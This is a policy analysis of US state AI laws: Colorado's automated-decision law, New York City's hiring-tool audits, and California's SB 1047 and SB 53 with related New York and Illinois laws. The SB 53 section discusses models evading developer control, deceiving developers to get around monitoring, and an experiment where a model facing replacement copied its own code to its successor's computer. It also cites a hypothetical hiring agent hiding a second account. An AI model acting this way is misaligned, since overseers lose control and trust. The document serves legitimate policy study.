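The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention AI, so a simple scoring formula may qualify. The bill has no category of high-risk AI and does not define algorithmic discrimination.

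The duties apply once ADMT *materially influences* a consequential decision. Its output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the choice. If the hiring agent ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the agent has materially influenced all 200 decisions, even though a person chose whom to interview. A tool that only puts the 200 applications into the same layout does not materially influence the decisions.

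The test for whether a system is covered is similar to the old one. Under the 2024 law, the system's output had to be capable of changing the outcome of a decision, and now it has to affect the outcome. The list of covered decisions is also similar, but it no longer includes legal services, and housing now means the lease or purchase of a home. The list of exclusions is longer. The law does not cover general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. It also does not cover a tool that summarises applications, unless the tool also produces a score, a recommendation or some other inference that materially influences the decision.

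The duties changed much more than the coverage did.

| Safeguard | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment and annual bias check | Deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Developer's documentation | Included bias testing and mitigation | Uses, training data categories, known risks and limits, instructions |
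| Notice before the decision | Normally direct to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the data's type and source | The decision and the system's role within 30 days; details of the system and data on request |
| Correction | Chance to correct wrong personal data | Instructions for correcting it, on request; opinions, predictions and scores excluded |
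| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for at least three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for at least three years |

SB 24-205 required only "human review", which a clerk could have satisfied by glancing at a score and agreeing with it. The law now requires the reviewer to have the training and authority to override the decision, to consider the primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. But it also lets a company refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, and an employer with 10,000 rejected applicants may well try to use that exception.

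Discrimination is still illegal, but the law leaves enforcement mostly to lawsuits under existing civil rights statutes. When ADMT influenced the decision, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did. A contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is void, unless the developer complied with the law and the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend. This could help a staffing agency whose supplier would otherwise have shifted all liability to it.

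Lawsuits bring back the difficulties that Kaminski listed as reasons for regulating AI before it hurts anyone. The rejected 55-year-old applicant will learn that an agent ranked the applications, and can ask who made the agent and what data it used. But the notice will not include the results for other applicants over 50, and the agency no longer has to find them out. The agency must keep records that prove its compliance, such as version numbers and change logs, but these need not include selection rates by age.

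Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, as under the old law. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company must generally get 60 days to fix it before the case goes to court. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations.

### Reasons for the change and objections to it

SB 24-205, Colorado's 2024 AI law, covered only systems that were a substantial factor in listed decisions. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) is therefore unfair to it in contrasting the new law with one that treats every AI-adjacent business tool as high-risk. The article is right that the new law is "narrower and more operational", which was the aim. Before the bill existed, a working group appointed by the governor drafted a replacement, which Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*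 summarises as a move from prescriptive governance requirements to disclosure and transparency. The bill that followed had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

Businesses still think the law covers too much. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wants a higher bar than "non-de minimis" and prefers California's standard, under which ADMT must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's standard excludes a system if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who meets these conditions could take the hiring agent outside California's rules, but Colorado's would still apply.

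Much of the remaining debate is about the attorney general's rules, which he must adopt by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore some of what the legislature removed. After an adverse decision, a company would have to give the principal reasons, and citing "internal standards" would not be specific enough. If one of those reasons was a score, the company would have to disclose the score. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant who must pay a larger deposit learns that a system rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100.

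The department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed some of the changes on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but objected that several provisions still went beyond the statute. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay instead asked for stronger rules.

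### Whether the category or the duties came first

Every duty in the table that disappeared entirely was about discrimination. A company cannot take reasonable care against, assess or report a harm that the statute no longer defines, but notice, correction and human review do not depend on that definition. On this view, the change of category made the law less demanding.

California's rules are a reason to doubt that. They also regulate ADMT in decisions about jobs, housing and credit, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that they generally require a business to let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Colorado's law has no opt-out. A law that uses the ADMT category can evidently impose heavier duties, and Colorado's legislature could have kept an impact assessment for covered ADMT.

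The order of events also suggests that lawmakers probably chose a category to suit the lighter duties they already wanted. Polis asked for a revision when he signed the 2024 law, legislators spent two years trying to produce one, and his working group had settled on disclosure before there was a bill. The lawsuit then gave lawmakers another reason to drop the word "discrimination", because it challenged that part of the law as unconstitutional. But once discrimination was out of the definitions, it would have been awkward to keep any duty to look for it.

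### New York City's audit of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, also a discrimination law, requires independent bias audits, which neither Colorado law required. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

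The audit centres on the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. The combinations can matter a great deal, as in this invented example with 400 applicants:

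| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selected 90 of the 200 men (45 percent) and 80 of the 200 women (40 percent), so the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 45, or 0.89. It also selected 90 of the 200 white applicants and 80 of the 200 Black applicants, which gives the same ratio for Black applicants. But it selected Black women at only 60 percent of the rate for the most selected groups, a much larger gap than either ratio shows.

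Federal employment guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has met the city's audit requirement and can keep using the tool, though the ratio may expose it to a lawsuit under other laws. The audit also leaves out age, so the hiring agent that marks down everyone over 50 could still get excellent results. Colorado's 2024 law would have required the agency to look for age bias, but would have let it choose its own metrics without requiring an independent auditor.

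For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and the employer judges whether any of these applies. When an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has decided its tool is exempt, uses no tool, or is ignoring the law.

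*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports that the law did not clearly define covered tools or independent auditors, so vendors, employers and auditors largely worked out the definitions themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

The city's own checks did not make up for this. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible department received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

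New York's experience is a reason for Colorado to resist the higher threshold that CCIA wants. If a law covers a tool only when it largely takes over the decision, an employer can keep a person nominally in charge and conclude that it owes no one a notice. Colorado's companies will also classify their own systems, but they will find it harder to argue that a ranking had only a trivial effect than that it didn't outweigh everything else. The low number of complaints in New York is also worrying for Colorado. Its attorney general will depend partly on rejected applicants to report missing notices, and applicants who never got one may not know that software was involved.

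## California's SB 1047 and its definition of critical harm

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, addressed AI models that might help kill large numbers of people or cause enormous damage, rather than the hiring, lending and other decisions that Colorado's laws cover. The final version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, so no company had to comply.

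### Critical harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a *critical harm* as any of the following, if a model covered by the bill "caused or materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
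- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity"

The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A June 2024 draft compared the model to a human "with the requisite mental state", but the final text omitted those words, so a court would have had to decide what mental state to assume.

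SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", although SB 53 later used a threshold of more than 50 people. Its provision on weapons also set no dollar threshold. If a radiological device contaminated a port and caused $2 billion in damage but injured few people, it would have qualified as a critical harm only under the clause on other harms of comparable severity. That clause covered harms the legislature had not foreseen, but it gave developers little idea of what else to guard against.

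The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier version excluded any harm that would not be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, pointed out that this might exempt a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee narrowed the exclusion to information but still called it imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI.

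### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing would have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

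From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million requirement. If cheaper computing had cut the price of a training run from $150 million to $75 million, a developer could have trained an equally dangerous model without being subject to the bill, and only the legislature could have changed that.

In June 2024, the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of the computing in SB 1047's main threshold. The committee's staff were more worried about fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens, about a 65-millionth of that number. Someone could therefore make a safe model unsafe with far less computing than would make them legally responsible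 for it. The staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee the model's safety against all such changes.

The legislature later added the $10 million minimum. As a result, the final text, read literally, did not count a copy fine-tuned for less than that as a "covered model derivative", the bill's term for the modified copies a developer also had to consider. This might not have helped the original developer much, because the developer's tests still had to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and a court could have found that the original model materially enabled the harm.

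### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and adopt a written *safety and security protocol*. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its tests and the conditions for shutting the model down. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for following the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy.

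The computing threshold let the bill require all this in advance, because a company knows how much computing it plans to use before it knows what the model can do. An earlier draft had exempted developers who could certify before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", since developers would have to train the model to find out. The list of harms does less than the threshold to explain the protocol, since Colorado's 2024 law required a comparable risk-management programme for discrimination.

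Anthropic (2024), an AI developer the bill would have covered, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Several companies already had safety protocols like those the bill would have required, but Anthropic noted that nothing prevented them from making misleading statements about their protocols or test results.

The bill also required developers to test a model before releasing it or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company would have had to test an unreleased model before using it to write commercial software, for example. The tests had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and the developer had to record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Naming specific harms helps evaluators, who can check whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen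 or can break into a simulated power grid, but nobody can design a test for "other grave harms". The need for testing also doesn't depend on a model's size, and a small model trained on biology might need it more than a large chatbot.

*Full shutdown* meant that the developer could promptly stop training the model and stop every copy the developer controlled. After objections from the open-source community, the Assembly committee clarified that this did not include copies other people controlled. Full shutdown is an obvious safeguard against a model that commits crimes with little supervision. It is much less useful against weapons, because switching off a model does not take back the instructions it has already given someone.

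If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. This was the bill's strictest rule, but it did not create a licensing system. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stressed that the bill relied on companies' own assessments and required no government permission. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols.

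A ban on release is easiest to justify when a model could cause mass deaths, which no payment can undo, or when its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be made public, because the developer could not recall them. A ban is harder to justify for property damage, which insurance or a lawsuit might cover.

From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether the developer was complying. The developer would have had to publish a redacted report but not to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The June draft was stricter in one respect, since from 2028 it would have required an auditor's certificate before a developer could release a model. The cost threshold made audits practical by limiting them to companies that could afford them. But outside audits are not a safeguard specific to weapons or cyberattacks, and New York City requires them for hiring tools.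 Anthropic worried that auditors would have to judge something as vague as "reasonable care", and that poorly run audits might not focus on the core safety issues.

### Incidents that increased the risk

Developers had 72 hours to report an *AI safety incident* to the attorney general. The bill defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by means of any of the following:

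- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- the theft, accidental release, malicious use or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

SB 1047 would have required developers to report certain incidents even if nobody had been hurt. For example, a developer would have had to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights even if the thief had not used them yet. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires a report only after one of the outcomes it lists has occurred. Early warning matters more for harms as severe as the ones in SB 1047.

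The word "demonstrably" still set a fairly high standard. For example, the hiring agent kept working through its second account without any user asking it to, but it would be hard to show that this made a catastrophe more likely. The case for a report would be much stronger if a model that was good at hacking did the same on its developer's own servers. The 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic considered too short, did not follow from the definition.

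### Customer checks, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 1047 also had rules for companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. It also had to be able to shut down the computing resources involved. A cluster was large enough if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, reaching the bill's main threshold would take about twelve days:

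10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

These checks follow almost entirely from the computing threshold. An operator can measure computing without knowing anything about weapons, and the same checks would have worked in a bill about discrimination. The policy writer Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the public debate had barely touched on these checks.

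The whistleblower rules, however, protected warnings about AI models of any size. A developer of a covered model could not silence or punish employees who warned the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken the law. This protection suits such severe harm because employees may see signs of danger long before any damage occurs. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, endorsed these protections, while Anthropic thought they were too broad and open to abuse.

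For a first violation that caused injury, death, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the penalty would be at most $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. Without such harm or threat, the attorney general could still ask a court to order the developer to comply.

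### The veto as a dispute about categories

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing needed to develop a model or on a system's "actual risks". He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained in June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses.

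These objections call for different solutions. A small model that can design pathogens is dangerous because of what it can do, so a law meant to cover it should sort models by capability. Sorting them by the setting in which they are used would not help much, because someone making a weapon is not using AI in a hospital or to screen job applicants.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office mocked Newsom's veto message for arguing that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The criticism is a little unfair, because a size threshold can both miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones. But the veto left both kinds unregulated by the state. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, gave a practical reason for starting with the most expensive models: it keeps barriers low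 for startups and small businesses.

The blogger thezvi also replied that the bill regulated the release of models, not their functions, and that once a model was found safe to release, its developer was "in the clear". This answers much of Newsom's complaint about basic functions, since a company using a covered model for customer service would not have needed a separate assessment for that use. But "in the clear" is an overstatement, because developers still faced annual audits and had to report incidents after release.

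The deeper disagreement was about whether a model can be dangerous in itself. Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) compared models to computer chips and argued that lawmakers should regulate the finished product, since the same image sensor can go into a phone or a hidden camera. thezvi answered that people can quickly adapt a capable general-purpose model to almost any use, and that a developer who publishes the weights has no control over what they do with it. A reader of Understanding AI thought that regulating finished systems would be enough if AI were only as dangerous as chips, but that if it might become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, its components should be treated more like fissile material.

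Lofgren and Eshoo proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons. They also thought the bill prioritised speculative misuse over existing problems, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. Their proposal is sensible for pathogens, which someone still has to grow, but a cyberattack needs no laboratory. For cyberattacks, thezvi's argument is more convincing than the comparison with chips.

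Some supporters doubted that the choice of categories was Newsom's real reason for the veto. A few days earlier, he had said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, which covering smaller models would have made worse. Ball welcomed the veto but was alarmed by the alternative it pointed to. He warned that rules for "high stakes" uses tend to grow until they cover practically everything valuable and require paperwork for each new use.

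Newsom's expert group later came closer to the bill's approach. Its June 2025 final report found that computing thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI agreed that they were the best choice available, provided lawmakers could update them quickly and regularly. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations.

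## The catastrophic-risk laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report certain incidents, but it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with nearly the same definitions, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a common state model for regulating frontier developers.

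### What counts as a catastrophic risk

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or releasing the model. The harm must result from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

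- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in share value as property damage. The wording on public information deals with part of a problem that the Assembly committee had raised about SB 1047, because a developer can no longer excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

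The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up over time. If a model committed 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, its victims would lose $2 billion, but the developer could argue that no single fraud came near the threshold. The attorney general might reply that the whole campaign was one incident, and the law does not define "incident".

SB 53 also covers fewer crimes than SB 1047, which covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 53 omits arson, for example, so if an unsupervised model burned down an empty refinery, the fire would count only if the model had carried out a cyberattack or evaded somebody's control. However, evading control counts under SB 53 even if it involves no crime, and SB 1047 had no provision on evading control.

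*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, defends the list by arguing that each item would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. That reason fits designing a pathogen, but evading human control is not an expert skill. The analysis's other reason fits evasion better, which is that frontier models can act with little or no prompting and so can escape control in ways that earlier technology could not.

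California's law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A model qualifies if its training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10^26 operations. Models below that threshold are not covered, however capable they are. Most of the duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

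### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*, and three of them require actual harm.

| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Yes, presumably on the scale in the definition |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
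| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

SB 53 requires a report about stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is injured, though one injury is enough, far fewer than 50 casualties. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California but had not yet used them, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours.

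That leaves deception as the only early warning, and it counts only if the model deceives its developer, not a customer. The hiring agent that hid a second account from the staffing agency would not qualify unless the agency had also trained the model. The deception must also make a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer is usually in the best position to judge this but also has reasons to doubt it.

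Finally, deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. This exemption is reasonable because without it, the companies that tested hardest for deception would have the most to report. But it also excludes much of the existing evidence. The Assembly committee illustrated loss of control with experiments, including one in which a model that was about to be replaced copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. A developer that saw this in a test built to look for it would not have to report it, but the exemption would not apply if it happened during an ordinary test of programming ability.

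A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. All these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor an annual summary that does not name the companies.

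### What else SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company:

- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies protections, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside parties to assess the risks and protections
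- secures the weights of unreleased models
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight

The framework must also cover industry standards, internal governance and how it will be updated. The company must review it every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

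Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, the report mostly lists basic product information: the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that only uses a model internally does not have to publish a report, because the duty begins when outsiders get access.

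For internal use of their models, large developers must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The committee thought these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before release. The summaries are confidential, and they can be no better than the assessments the company decides to carry out.

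The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban largely fixes the problem of misleading statements, which Anthropic raised in 2024.

Under California's law, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model and then hid a fatal incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under the clause. Such a start-up could exist, because a well-funded AI company can spend heavily on training before it earns much. New York's amended law and the Illinois law have the same gap.

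SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling, or punish them for telling, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

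SB 53's whistleblower protections cover general-purpose models of any size, unlike the rest of the law. But they protect few people. An engineer who makes models run faster and notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of illegal conduct. A dangerous release may be legal under SB 53, so the general statute may not protect an engineer who reports one.

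### No minimum standard of safety

According to the committee, SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and prescribes no particular standards. The bill does not set a level of risk above which a company must keep a model off the market. A developer could set its threshold for dangerous biological capabilities so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. It would still comply with the law if it described the threshold honestly and followed the rest of its framework.

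The case for the law is that publication puts pressure on companies. The committee cited a comparison Newsom's expert group made with the tobacco industry, where cigarette makers knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. A duty to publish would have made the concealment much harder. But the comparison also shows the limits of disclosure, since companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after the danger was public knowledge.

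SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, unlike the voluntary frameworks before it. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. The attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that commits to a specific test before every release and then skips it, while a developer that commits only to "appropriate testing" faces much less risk of a fine.

Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law provides for no routine inspections or audits that would uncover violations.

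### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it was treating as its first with "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety plan. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, meaning protections in case the model itself deceived people or worked against them. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

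OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it intended to clarify it.

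The two sides were therefore arguing about how to read a document that OpenAI had written, and the law set no separate standard for whether the release was safe. SB 53 has no rule for resolving such an ambiguity. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule would encourage developers to write precise frameworks. Good faith would not clearly have excused OpenAI if its reading was wrong, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements and not the duty to follow one's own framework.

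Outsiders also could not easily judge OpenAI's factual claim. OpenAI had tested for autonomy using proxies, tasks that stand in for the ability in question, and had relied partly on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project could compare the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model, but could not examine the internal evidence.

### What California removed in September 2025

SB 53 was stricter when the state Senate passed it 37 to 0. Legislators then amended it on September 5, 2025, days before the session ended. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the new text. In its analysis, the committee wrote that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the changes.

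California lawmakers dropped a proposed requirement for outside audits. According to an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, developers would have needed an annual third-party audit of whether they were following their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

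The amendments also limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The committee's explanation of the reporting system does not fully reflect this change, since it still describes a way to identify and reduce potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. The earlier version would have served that purpose much better, because under the amended one the state will often learn of stolen model weights or a loss of control only after someone has been hurt.

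Other changes reduced the number of companies covered and weakened the rules for them. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, only to provide confidential summaries. The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology can make recommendations instead.

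The definition of catastrophic risk also changed, mainly by gaining exclusions, but the committee lists no change to the casualty or damage thresholds. California therefore dropped audits and early warnings while still legislating against the same catastrophes. This supports the bargaining account of where safeguards come from more directly than the rewriting of New York's bill does, because the legislature's own staff gave the opponents' concerns as the reason for the changes.

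### New York's two versions

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. According to Willkie (2025), it would have required large developers to write a safety protocol and put safeguards in place, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's revised draft from that spring defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a weapon of mass destruction or through a serious crime by a model acting with limited human intervention.

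The draft would have given developers 72 hours to report a *safety incident*, even if it injured no one. It defined the term much as SB 1047 had defined an AI safety incident, so the theft of a model's weights could count before anyone had used them.

The draft also covered smaller models produced by *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a larger one. That provision would have addressed part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models might be just as dangerous as large ones. The current law has no such provision, so a distilled model is covered only if its own training exceeds the computing threshold.

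New York seems to have dropped its requirement for outside audits before the vote. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, required an annual outside audit, and so did the revised draft. But for the passed version, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists an annual review by the developer and no audit.

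Governor Kathy Hochul then opened negotiations with a proposal that matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, and the sponsors negotiated to restore some of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it. She did so a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes. The replacement became law on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

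The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost unchanged from SB 53. It drops the ban on dangerous releases and no longer requires reports of most incidents that injure nobody. It also omits the whistleblower protections that were in both the bill as introduced and the revised draft.

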